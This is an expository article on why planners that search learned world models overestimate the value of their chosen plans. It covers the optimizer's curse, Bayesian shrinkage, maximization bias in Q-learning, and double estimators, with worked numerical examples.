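# Overestimation in learned world models under heavy planning search

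## How a planner uses a learned model, and what it means to overestimate

A world model is a learned function that takes the current state of a machine's surroundings and a proposed action, and predicts the next state and often a reward, which is a number for how good the step was. A planner searches the world model for the action or action sequence with the best predicted score. Researchers combine the two in robotics and game playing so that a machine can compare courses of action before it takes one. However, learned predictions contain errors, and a planner that picks the plan with the best predicted score tends to pick one whose score those errors have raised. Overestimation is the score predicted for the chosen plan minus the score that plan earns when the machine executes it.

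### States, rewards and returns

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by collecting rewards. At each time step $t$, the environment is in a state $s_t$, the program takes an action $a_t$, and the environment returns a reward $r_t = R(s_t, a_t)$ and moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. For a robot in a maze, the state might hold its position and speed, the action might be the force on each joint, and the reward might be 1 at the exit and 0 everywhere else. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

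The quantity to maximise is the discounted return, which Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines as the sum of all rewards from step $t$ onward, with later ones weighted less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, keeps the sum finite and favours reaching a goal sooner. In Murphy's example, with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17. The effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is a rough measure of how many steps ahead rewards still contribute substantially to the return. It is 100 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 10 steps at $\gamma = 0.9$.

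A value function gives the return to expect from a given starting point. There are two versions, one for a state and one for a state together with a first action:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s], \qquad Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s, a_t = a]$$

Both depend on the policy, since a good driver can expect more reward than a bad one from the same position on the road. The true values are almost never available, so a neural network learns to estimate them from experience. A hat marks a learned estimate, so $\hat V$ is the estimate of $V$.

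### From a model to a plan

Camera images are large and contain much detail irrelevant to the task, so many world models predict in a compressed form. An encoder turns each observation into a list of numbers $z$, the latent state, and the model predicts the next latent state from the current one. *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) describes a widely used design with five learned parts: the encoder, the latent dynamics that predict the next $z$, a reward model, a value function, and a policy that suggests promising actions to the planner. This design never reconstructs the image, though some other models do predict full frames.

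To score a candidate plan, the planner encodes the current observation as $z_0$, feeds in the first action, takes the predicted $\hat z_1$, feeds that back in with the second action, and continues for $N$ steps. The resulting trajectory is a rollout, and $N$ is the planner's horizon. The score adds up the predicted rewards along the way and then adds a value estimate for the last predicted state:

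$$\hat S(a_0, \dots, a_{N-1}) = \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \gamma^k\, \hat r(\hat z_k, a_k) + \gamma^N\, \hat V(\hat z_N), \qquad \hat z_0 = z_0$$

The last term estimates the return after step $N$. A planner without it would ignore any consequence beyond its horizon, which is the reason *Dream-MPC* (2026) gives for adding a learned value function. *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2022), the forerunner of TD-MPC2, had already used model rollouts for short-term rewards and a value function for long-term return. The value term can easily make up most of the score. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards that arrive evenly over time, it would account for about 90% of the score at a horizon of 10 steps and 74% at 30.

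Some planners have no reward, only an image of the goal. In *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026), a plan's score is the mean squared difference between its predicted final latent state and the encoded goal image, taken over 256 image patches with 1,280 numbers each. This score is a cost, so lower is better.

Planners of both kinds usually run inside a loop called model predictive control. The machine observes where it is, the planner searches for the best-scoring action sequence, and the machine executes only the first action before the loop repeats. Because each round begins from a real observation, prediction errors from the previous round do not carry over. The search may sample sequences at random, follow gradients or grow a tree.

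Some systems replan less often. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (Yin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard evaluation of DINO-WM, a model that predicts image features, on a task of pushing a T-shaped block into place. The planner scores 9,000 rollouts, and the system executes all 25 actions of the winning plan before taking a new observation, for at most three rounds. The system therefore can't use new observations to correct an overrated plan while carrying it out.

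### Where a score goes wrong

The score depends on the predicted states $\hat z_k$, the predicted rewards $\hat r$, and the final value estimate $\hat V$. All three are learned, and each can be wrong. A small invented example shows how their errors add up.

A delivery robot considers driving through a narrow doorway. It plans two steps ahead with $\gamma = 0.9$. The model predicts rewards of 1 and 2 and a final value of 10, so the plan's predicted return is $1 + 0.9 \times 2 + 0.81 \times 10 = 10.9$. When the robot carries out the plan, it catches on the door frame during the first step. Its second reward is 0 and its return after that is 6, so the plan's actual return is $1 + 0 + 0.81 \times 6 = 5.86$. The overestimation is $10.9 - 5.86 = 5.04$.

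We can trace the error by running the same reward model and value function on the states the robot actually reached. Suppose they return 1 for the second reward and 8 for the final value.

| | First reward | Second reward | Final value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned estimates on the predicted states | 1 | 2 | 10 | 10.90 |
| Learned estimates on the states reached | 1 | 1 | 8 | 8.38 |
| What the robot earned | 1 | 0 | 6 | 5.86 |

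Errors in the predicted states account for the drop of 2.52 points from the first row to the second. The other 2.52 would remain even with perfect state prediction. Of that, 0.90 comes from the reward model, which still predicts reward for a stuck robot, and 1.62 comes from the value function, which overestimates the robot's future return.

In real systems the first two kinds of error are mixed, because the reward model scores the states that the dynamics model predicts. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) separates them in a formal bound on the error in return. One term is the reward model's own error on a single step, and the other is the error caused by predicted states drifting from the true ones. A reward model that is accurate on every real state can therefore still assign the wrong return to a rollout.

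In *Events, Not Pixels*, Liu and Tang (2026) showed with Atari games that such a state error can be hard to see. They had world models predict 60 steps of play given recorded actions, used a separate detector to read rewards off the predicted frames, and compared the total reward with the game's actual total. Then they replaced a few predicted frames with real ones. Restoring only the steps around a reward or the end of an episode removed a median of 70% of the error in return, while restoring an equal number of random steps removed 17%. The frames around these events had slightly lower pixel error than the others.

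Most of the models in that experiment failed by missing real scoring events, but a model can also predict scoring that didn't happen. On the game Boxing, the model DIAMOND predicted a return of 6.67 when the true return was 2.31, and most of the excess came from stretches where no one had scored. This finding depends on the detector, because with DIAMOND's own reward model the error occurred mainly at the true scoring events. No planner had chosen the actions in either case, so some overestimation can be present before any search begins.

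The value estimate was the likely cause of overestimation in a navigation experiment in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026). A simulated robot had to reach a series of goals without touching hazards, and Younger compared the predicted return of each executed plan with the discounted return the robot then received. Every planner overestimated the return, by 2.05 to 2.19 at a horizon of 10 steps and by 2.41 to 2.56 at 30. These errors are large. At a horizon of 20 on the easier task, three of the planners averaged returns of only 2.1 to 2.6 over an entire episode, although episodes that ended early lower this average.

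Younger attributes the excess to how the value function was trained. Training penalised estimates that were too low more heavily than estimates that were too high, so that the value function would reflect the better actions in the data rather than the average ones. Planners that searched in quite different ways overestimated by nearly the same amount, as one would expect if most of the error came from the value function rather than the search.

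### Measuring overestimation

Control engineers usually minimise costs, whereas reinforcement learning maximises rewards, so the order of subtraction in the definition of overestimation depends on the convention. Younger's planner, for instance, uses the rollout score multiplied by −1, plus a small penalty for control effort. When the score is a cost, a plan looks too good if its predicted cost is too low, so overestimation is the realised cost minus the predicted cost. In both conventions, a positive number then means that the plan looked better than it was. Many papers call this quantity optimism.

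For a planner that steers towards a goal image, *PhyLatent* (2026) writes out both halves of the comparison. With $A$ a plan of 25 steps, $z_g$ the encoded goal and $z(o^A_{t+25})$ the encoding of the image the machine really ends up seeing,

$$J_{\text{pred}}(A) = \lVert \hat z_{t+25}(A) - z_g \rVert^2, \qquad J_{\text{obs}}(A) = \lVert z(o^A_{t+25}) - z_g \rVert^2$$

and overestimation is $J_{\text{obs}} - J_{\text{pred}}$. Both terms pass through the same encoder. If the encoder gives nearly the same numbers to a block that is in place and one that is slightly askew, both costs can be low and the overestimation close to zero while the task has failed. The measure catches errors of prediction relative to the planner's own score. It cannot reveal that the score was a poor stand-in for the task.

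The realised score also depends on what the machine does after the first action. Murphy gives an example with a perfectly accurate model. Going up leads to one of two states with equal probability, and each state needs a different second action to earn 30. A plan that fixes both actions in advance has an expected score of 15, but a machine that goes up and sees which state it is in before choosing the second action always gets 30. The overestimation is therefore 15 − 30 = −15. (A planner comparing fixed plans would go down, for a certain 20.) Replanning can thus hide some overestimation, because the machine can change a plan that would have failed if carried through.

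Younger counted everything the robot received from that step on, including after later replanning. In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) instead reset a simulator to a saved state and executed each candidate plan exactly as proposed over a short window, which isolates the error in that one plan. Figures from the two designs would not be comparable even if they were in the same units.

### Average error and error on the chosen plan

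World models learn by reducing their average prediction error on recorded data. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) explains that this training rewards agreement with observed futures, while planning depends on correctly comparing the consequences of many candidate actions, most of which nobody has tried. Murphy calls this objective mismatch and gives the example of a model with limited capacity that learns to predict background pixels well and small moving objects badly, because the background makes up most of the image.

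*Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) tested how much planning success can differ between models with similar prediction error. In a small grid world, an agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal while two irrelevant objects moved at random. The researchers added noise to a perfect model, either to the irrelevant parts of the state or mostly to the relevant ones. Two of the noisy models differed by only 1% in total prediction error, but the same planner reached the goal in 97% of episodes with one and 37% with the other. The experiment shows that a model with low average error can still work badly for planning. Because the researchers added the errors by hand, it doesn't show how often training produces such a model.

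Search adds a further problem, even when the model's errors are spread evenly over the state. The planner picks the candidate plan with the best score, and a plan can score best because it is good or because the model overestimates it. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) describes the optimiser as concentrating on action sequences whose learned error is favourable. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) connects this to the optimiser's curse, the tendency of the best of many noisy estimates to be too high.

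Suppose the delivery robot could also have taken a corridor, with predicted rewards of 1 and 1 and a final value of 7, for a score of 7.57. The predicted rewards are correct, but the true final value is 6, so the corridor would have earned 6.76, an overestimation of 0.81. Averaged over both plans, the model overestimates by about 2.9. But the planner picks the doorway because its score is higher, at 10.9, and that score is 5.04 too high. The robot earns 0.9 less than it would have in the corridor. If both scores had been too high by the same amount, the planner would have chosen correctly, because adding the same error to every plan's score doesn't change their order.

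Liu and colleagues measured the same contrast on a trained model used to steer a simulated four-legged robot through a maze. At 300 saved states, they executed eight action sequences from the training data and eight found by gradient search, then measured the robot's final squared distance from its current subgoal in latent space. The actual distance exceeded the predicted distance by an average of 1.9 for the recorded actions and 17.4 for the plans found by search. Testing the model only on recorded actions would have missed nearly all of the error on the plans found by search.

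The plans from search still worked better than the recorded ones when executed, even though the model heavily overestimated them and scored the recorded ones more accurately. When the plan the model scored highest in each set of eight was executed, the search plan ended at an average distance of 24.3 from the subgoal and the recorded one at 30.1. This is probably because the experimenters had matched the recorded actions to the robot's current state and not to its goal.

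## Why the best of many noisy estimates is too high

In the maze experiment with the four-legged robot, the model's predictions were much further off for plans found by search than for recorded actions. Some of that gap would appear with any noisy estimates, including people's. In an auction, people who overestimate an item's value tend to bid more, so the winner tends to pay too much. Economists call this the winner's curse. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth 8 dollars in which the winning bid averaged 10.01 dollars.

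### A short proof

Suppose a planner compares $N$ plans. Plan $i$ has a true value $\mu_i$ and an estimated value $\hat\mu_i$. The estimates are unbiased, which means that the error $\hat\mu_i - \mu_i$ averages zero for each plan taken alone. Let $c$ be the plan with the highest estimate, which the planner chooses, and $b$ the plan with the highest true value. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, proves the result with two inequalities:

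$$\hat\mu_c - \mu_c \;\ge\; \hat\mu_c - \mu_b \;\ge\; \hat\mu_b - \mu_b$$

The left one holds because $\mu_b$ is at least as large as $\mu_c$, and the right one because $\hat\mu_c$ is at least as large as $\hat\mu_b$. The noise has no influence on which plan is $b$, so the last expression averages zero. The other two must therefore average zero or more. For the middle expression, this means that the expected maximum of the estimates is at least the maximum of the true values:

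$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i \hat\mu_i\big] \ge \max_i \mu_i$$

The expression on the left is the overestimation of the chosen plan. It exceeds the middle expression by $\mu_b - \mu_c$, the value lost by not choosing the best plan, which decision theorists call regret. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) stresses that a method can do well on one of these three quantities and badly on another. For the delivery robot, the doorway's score of 10.9 was 4.14 above the corridor's true value of 6.76. Adding the robot's regret of 0.9 gives the overestimation of 5.04.

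*Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (Van Hasselt, 2013) proves that the highest estimate is too high on average unless every truly best option is certain to receive the top estimate, in which case the average error is zero. This condition can hold when a single plan is far ahead of the rest, but not when two equally good plans have independent noise.

### How the error grows with the number of options

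In the simplest case, $N$ options have the same true value, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation $\sigma$. The overestimation is then the expected value of the largest error. An integral in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives this value exactly, and a simple formula gives an upper bound.

| Number of options | Expected largest error | Upper bound $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ |
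|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85σ | 1.48σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 2.15σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 3.03σ |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ | 3.72σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86σ | 5.26σ |

*Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) derives the bound in a few steps. Write $X_i$ for the errors and take any positive number $\delta$. The exponential of the largest $\delta X_i$ is no bigger than the sum of all $N$ exponentials, and each of these averages $e^{\delta^2\sigma^2/2}$ for a normal error. Taking logarithms gives

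$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i X_i\big] \le \frac{\ln N}{\delta} + \frac{\delta\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $\delta = \sqrt{2\ln N}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$. The argument does not require the errors to be independent. If they are, the bound also grows at the correct rate for large $N$, although it is well above the exact value when there are few options.

This growth is slow. Going from a thousand options to a million raises the expected largest error by half. In the DINO-WM evaluation with the T-shaped block, the planner scored 9,000 rollouts. The winner of 9,000 equally good plans with independent errors would look about 3.8$\sigma$ better than it was, according to an approximation in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024). Reducing the noise helps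 much more than searching less. Halving $\sigma$ halves the overestimation, while cutting the search from 1,000 plans to 100 lowers it by less than a quarter.

### The optimizer's curse and its Bayesian correction

James Smith and Robert Winkler, two decision analysts at Duke University, named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Their example is an executive who picks the project with the highest estimated value and is, on average, disappointed. The average disappointment is largest when all the options have the same true value. Smith and Winkler also considered three options with true values of $-\Delta$, 0 and $\Delta$ and estimates with a standard deviation of 1. With $\Delta = 1$, the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen option's value by 0.54 on average. With $\Delta = 2$, the figures are 92% and 0.21.

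Those overestimates come from *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007), which replaced figures that were too low. The original paper gave 0.22 for $\Delta = 1$. That number appears to be the gap between the winning estimate and the true value of the best option, so it omits the regret of about 0.32 from sometimes choosing a worse option.

Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, points out that the curse lies in the forecast and that the decision itself may be perfectly good. Smith and Winkler's correction accordingly starts with the forecast. It treats each estimate as evidence and combines it with a prior, which is a distribution describing what the true values are like before anyone looks at the estimates. If the true values are normally distributed with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and estimate $i$ has independent normal noise with standard deviation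 $\sigma_i$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\mu_i \mid \hat\mu_i] = m + b_i(\hat\mu_i - m), \qquad b_i = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma_i^2}$$

The factor $b_i$ is between 0 and 1, so the correction shrinks every estimate towards the prior mean. A precise estimate hardly moves, while one whose noise is as large as the spread of true values moves halfway to the mean. In *SAGE* (2026), a system that tunes prompts for language models, the noise was larger than that spread, so the correction removed more than half of a typical winner's measured lead.

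Shrinkage works because each shrunken estimate is the average true value among all cases that would produce the observed estimate, and picking the highest shrunken estimate doesn't change that average. An unbiased estimate is right on average over many repeated measurements of a fixed true value, but the planner has only one set of estimates, and the true values are unknown. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) proves that selection needs no further adjustment after shrinkage, provided the options come from the prior.

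That condition is the weak point, and Ben-Haim asks in the notes where the distributions would come from. One answer is to estimate them from the data. The estimates vary both because the options differ and because of noise, so subtracting the noise variance from their total variance gives an estimate of $\tau^2$. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tried this on language models that rewrote their own instructions, four versions at a time. Hu and Tang scored each version on a small set of questions and again on a larger held-out set. When the small set had 16 questions, the winner's lead over the average version was 5.0 points too high. Shrinking the leads brought their average to within 0.6 points of the held-out figure, although the shrinkage factor from any single run was imprecise.

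Mudd and colleagues tested the method on 167 online experiments that Meta had run twice. Taking the first result at face value gave the largest average error. Shrinking all results with a common prior variance cut the error by 12%, and letting that variance differ between experiments cut it by 21%.

### When the choice is still good, and when it isn't

Suppose the true values and the noise both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The estimates then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, and the shrinkage factor is one half. The best of 1,000 estimates averages $\sqrt{2} \times 3.24 = 4.58$, while the true value of the plan with that estimate averages half as much, 2.29.

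| Plans searched | Winning estimate | True value of the winner | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

Overestimation and the true value of the chosen plan both more than double from the first row to the last. If only the true value matters, the planner should search all 1,000 plans. The Bayesian correction would halve every estimate without changing their order, so the planner would choose the same plan but predict its value more accurately.

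When the model scores some plans much more accurately than others, however, picking the highest estimate can select a worse plan. Suppose the model scores 100 plans almost perfectly and another 100 with noise of standard deviation 3, and true values are standard normal in both groups. The top-scoring plan in the first group has an estimate and a true value of about 2.5. In the second group, the estimates have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1 + 9} = 3.16$, so the highest is about 7.9. The shrinkage factor is $1/(1+9) = 0.1$, so that plan's true value is only about 0.8.

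A planner that compares raw scores takes the plan at 7.9 almost every time. Searching only the well-modelled group would have yielded 2.5, so adding the 100 badly modelled candidates lowers the result by 1.7. Searching more badly modelled plans would eventually make up the loss, but only after hundreds of trillions of them. With the Bayesian correction, the 7.9 shrinks to 0.8 and the planner usually chooses the well-modelled plan. The correction requires information about which estimates are noisy.

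### Shared errors and unequal biases

An error that raises every plan's score equally makes the forecast too high but doesn't change which plan is chosen, because their order stays the same. Smith and Winkler give the example of several ways to develop an oil field, all valued using the same estimate of how much oil is in the ground.

Real errors are usually shared in part. If the errors of any two plans have a correlation of $\rho$, the expected largest error is

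$$\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\;\times\;(\text{the expected largest of } N \text{ independent standard normal errors})$$

With a correlation of $\rho = 0.9$ between the plans' errors, the expected overestimate for the best of 1,000 plans is about 1.0σ, compared with 3.24σ for independent errors. Two plans that differ only in their last action pass through the same predicted states until then, so the errors in a planner's estimates are probably far from independent. The error that all new plans share still matters when the planner compares the best of them with an alternative that doesn't have that error, such as standing still or keeping an existing plan. If the model overrates all new plans by 5, a planner could abandon a good plan for a worse one.

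So far we have assumed that each estimate is right on average. A trained model's estimates can instead be consistently too high for some plans and too low for others, and the planner then selects for bias as well as noise, as *Decision System Engineering* notes. Averaging more predictions from the same model doesn't remove this bias.

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show how large the effect can be. They simulated a programme that assigns refugees to cities, and built the simulation so that no assignment rule could raise employment above what random assignment achieves. They then fitted a predictive model, used it to choose assignments and evaluated the result with model predictions, as earlier studies had done. The method reported gains of about 60% where the true gain was zero. Published estimates for real refugee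 data ranged from 22% to 75%. (One of the teams behind those estimates has since established gains with a method that doesn't rely on a predictive model.)

A common safeguard is to choose a decision with one model and evaluate it with a second trained on separate data. Bastani and colleagues prove that this can fail even when both models predict held-out data accurately, because both can have the same bias. For instance, methods that prevent overfitting pull predictions towards zero where data are scarce. The resulting error may be small on past decisions but large on those an optimiser selects. A similar problem arises with learned world models, since search can lead to states and actions that the training data hardly cover.

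### Heavy-tailed errors

Very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution but more common under a heavy-tailed one, where the logarithmic growth law no longer holds. For independent errors with any finite variance, a general bound that van Hasselt cites limits the overestimation only to $\sigma\sqrt{N-1}$. With 1,000 options, this bound is 31.6σ, nearly ten times the overestimation for normally distributed errors.

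Heavy-tailed errors also change what a high score implies about a plan's true value. If the true values are still standard normal but the errors follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the chance of an error above $x$ falls roughly as $1/x^3$. The largest of 1,000 such errors averages about 14, and the largest of a million about 140. A very high score $s$ is then far more likely to come from a huge error than from an exceptional true value, and the plan's expected true value is only about $4/s$. That is about 0.2 for a score of 20 and 0.1 for a score of 40.

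Therefore, beyond some point, searching more plans makes the choice worse. In the limit, the highest-scoring plan is on average no better than one picked at random. A planner that applied Bayes' rule would prefer a moderately high score to an extreme one. Shrinking every score by the same factor cannot produce this preference. If the true values had the heavy tail instead of the errors, and the errors were normal, an extreme score would usually reflect an extreme true value.

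In a learned model, heavy-tailed errors could come from occasional plans that take the model far outside its training data. A planner that tests only a few plans may never test one of these, but a large search is likely to find some and will then rank the most overrated of them first.

### Why no formula removes the bias in general

According to Van Hasselt, Blumenthal and Cohen showed in 1968 that, for two normal distributions, no formula can estimate the maximum correctly on average whatever the true values are. He reports that later work extended the result to more options and other distributions.

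With normal noise, the average output of any formula changes smoothly as the true values change. But the quantity it has to match, $\max(\mu_1, \mu_2)$, has a kink where the two values are equal. Raising $\mu_1$ has no effect on the maximum while $\mu_1$ is the smaller value, but raises the maximum by the same amount once $\mu_1$ is the larger. A smooth curve can't match a kinked one everywhere, so every formula must be too high or too low on average for some true values.

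Bayesian shrinkage can also overestimate the maximum. In the example with 1,000 plans, if all the true values were 0, the highest shrunken estimate would still average 1.62. Shrinkage is right on average over the prior, but it can be wrong for any particular set of true values. Double estimators, which choose an option with one set of estimates and value it with another, tend to underestimate the maximum instead, as Zhu and Rigotti (2021) explain in *Self-correcting Q-Learning*.

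Van Hasselt cites a test in which researchers tuned a classifier on an artificial problem where its true error rate was 50%. The lowest error estimate among the settings they tried was 41.7%. Nested cross-validation, which scores each choice on data not used to make it, gave an estimate of 54.2%.

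## How Q-learning spreads the error, and what double estimators do

A planner's score usually ends with a learned value estimate, and many methods for training such estimates take a maximum at every step. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is the simplest of them. Suppose a program takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$. Q-learning then moves its estimate of $Q(s,a)$ part of the way towards a target:

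$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big[\underbrace{r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')}_{\text{target}} - Q(s,a)\Big]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves toward the target. The target is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and Q-learning takes that state's value to be the highest estimate among the actions available there. Training an estimate on a target that itself contains an estimate is called bootstrapping.

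The highest of several noisy estimates is too high on average, so the target is also too high on average, and the update passes part of the excess on to $Q(s,a)$. When the program later updates a state that leads to $s$, that excess can enter the new target. Researchers call this overestimation maximization bias.

### How a small error can reverse a path

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first analysis. They considered $n$ actions with the same true value and independent errors spread evenly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. The largest of $n$ such errors lies, on average, a fraction $n/(n+1)$ of the way up the interval, which puts it at

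$$c = \varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

The target is therefore too high by $\gamma c$ on average. Thrun and Schwartz then considered a path to a goal where this error recurs at every step and the only reward is 1 on arrival. The correct values shrink by a factor of $\gamma$ with each step away from the goal, so a robot can find the goal by moving towards higher values. With the repeated error, values far from the goal approach $\gamma c/(1-\gamma)$ instead of 0. If that number exceeds 1, which happens when $\gamma > 1/(1+c)$, the values rise with distance and the robot moves away from the goal. With five actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the threshold for $\gamma$ is 0.9375.

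On a long path, overestimating a single step can be enough to give a wrong action the highest value, because the correct values of neighbouring states far from the goal are nearly equal. For a path of 60 steps with five actions, Thrun and Schwartz calculated that $\varepsilon$ must be below 0.0094, whatever the discount factor.

They also trained a simulated robot to reach a goal around an obstacle, using six kinds of function approximator. The best approximator failed completely once $\gamma$ reached 0.98. One of the weaker ones often produced values 10 or more above their targets, even though no return could exceed 1.

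### A worked case, and why it is a worst case

Repeated backups can push the bias far beyond the error in any single estimate. Take a state with ten actions, each of which earns nothing and leads back to the same state, so that every action is worth 0. Suppose each backup replaces the stored values with their targets plus fresh, independent normal noise with standard deviation 1. The largest of ten such errors averages 1.54. If the current targets are too high by $b$, the next ones will be too high by $\gamma(b + 1.54)$. The bias stops growing when these are equal:

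$$b = \gamma(b + 1.54) \quad\Rightarrow\quad b = \frac{0.9 \times 1.54}{0.1} \approx 13.9 \quad \text{for } \gamma = 0.9$$

The bias is 1.4 after one backup and 9.0 after ten. With $\gamma = 0.99$ it would level off at about 152.

A bias of 13.9 in every value would leave the program's choices unchanged, but the bias depends on how many actions each state offers. With two actions instead of ten, the largest error averages 0.56 and the bias levels off at 5.1. A program choosing between a region with ten actions per state and one with two would choose the first even if the second's true value were 8 higher.

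This is a worst case partly because all ten actions tie and partly because the noise never averages out. It does average out in tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate value for every state and action. If the learning rate falls over time, each value becomes an average of many targets, and under standard conditions the table converges to the correct values.

Convergence can still be very slow. In *Double Q-learning* (2010), van Hasselt simulated a roulette player with 170 possible bets and the option of walking away, which is worth 0. Almost every one-dollar bet loses about 5 cents on average. Q-learning updated every action in each round, and after 100,000 rounds it valued each bet at more than 22 dollars. That run used a learning rate of $1/n$ at the $n$th update, which gives early, inflated targets as much weight as later ones. With a rate that fell more slowly, the estimates were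 about 9.60 dollars.

A neural network may never average the errors away, because an update for one state also changes its output for other states, sometimes unpredictably. Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* that more data and a larger network can't by themselves remove the resulting error. Overestimation can occur even without random noise. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) fitted a separate polynomial to the values of each of ten actions, using exact values at a few sampled states. All ten actions had the same true values, but each polynomial was fitted to a different set of states. The highest of the ten curves lay above the true values almost everywhere. A more flexible polynomial that passed through every sample made the overestimation worse, because it strayed further from the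 true values between samples.

Van Hasselt and colleagues also proved a lower bound that holds for errors from any source, independent or not. If $m$ actions have the same true value and their errors sum to zero with a mean square of $C$, the highest estimate is too high by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$. For ten actions and $C = 1$, this bound is one third.

### The double estimator

The bias arises because the same errors that make an option look best also raise its estimated value. Van Hasselt proposed using separate data for the two purposes:

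1. Split the samples for each option at random into two sets, A and B.
2. Average each set, which gives two independent estimates $\hat\mu^A_i$ and $\hat\mu^B_i$ for every option $i$.
3. Find the option $a^*$ with the highest A estimate.
4. Report the B estimate of that option, $\hat\mu^B_{a^*}$.

The proof that this can't overestimate on average is short. The B samples had no influence on which option won, so the winner's B estimate is still unbiased. Whichever option wins, its B estimate averages its true value $\mu_{a^*}$, and no option's true value exceeds the maximum. Averaging over all possible winners gives

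$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat\mu^B_{a^*}\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mu_{a^*}\big] \le \max_i \mu_i$$

The two sides are equal only if the A estimates always select a truly best option. Otherwise the double estimator is too low on average, by exactly the expected regret of the choice.

Double Q-learning applies this to value learning with two tables, $Q_A$ and $Q_B$. After each experience, a coin flip decides which table to update. If it is $Q_A$, the program finds the best next action according to $Q_A$ but takes its value from $Q_B$:

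$$Q_A(s,a) \leftarrow Q_A(s,a) + \alpha\Big[r + \gamma\, Q_B\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q_A(s',a')\big) - Q_A(s,a)\Big]$$

The update for $Q_B$ swaps the roles. If the two tables' errors were independent, the recursion in the worked case with ten worthless actions would become $b = \gamma b$, whose only solution is 0. In practice, each table learns from targets computed partly from the other, so their errors are not fully independent and the proof applies only approximately.

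In a standard textbook example, an episode starts in a state with two actions. Going right ends the episode with a reward of 0. Going left also gives a reward of 0, but leads to a second state with many actions, each of which ends the episode with a random reward with mean −0.1 and standard deviation 1. Without discounting, going left is worth −0.1, so going right is better.

Suppose the second state has ten actions and the program has tried each of them twice. Q-learning averages the two rewards for each action and takes the highest average. The expected estimate is $-0.1 + 1.54/\sqrt{2} = 0.99$, and left looks better than right in 99.7% of cases. The double estimator uses one reward to choose the action and the other to value it. Its estimate averages −0.1, and left looks better in 46% of cases. Q-learning would need about 240 tries of each action before its average estimate for going left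 fell below 0.

Weng, He and colleagues (2020), in *The Mean-Squared Error of Double Q-Learning*, ran both algorithms on a variant of this problem. Q-learning had a large probability of preferring left in the early episodes, but Double Q-learning did not.

Better choices don't require accurate values. In a small grid world with very noisy rewards, van Hasselt found that Double Q-learning earned much more reward than Q-learning over 10,000 steps, even though its estimate of the starting state's value was hardly more accurate.

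### How later methods choose and value

Several later algorithms keep two or more estimates but combine them differently.

| Method | What picks the next action | What values it |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | One estimate | The same estimate |
| Double Q-learning | One of two estimates | The other estimate |
| Double DQN | The current network | An older copy of the network |
| Clipped double Q-learning | A separate policy | The lower of two estimates |
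| Maxmin Q-learning | The lowest of $N$ estimates for each action | The same lowest estimate |
| Randomized Ensembled Double Q-learning | A separate policy | A minimum across an ensemble |

Double DQN is a small change to the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learned to play Atari games from screen images. DQN already kept an older copy of itself to supply stable training targets. In Double DQN, the current network selects the next action and the older copy estimates its value. Van Hasselt and colleagues compared predicted values with the returns the trained programs earned. DQN's predictions were far too high in some games, and its scores fell when the overestimation began. Double DQN's predictions were much closer, and its scores were more stable. These results are more than a decade old, and newer work uses Double DQN as a baseline.

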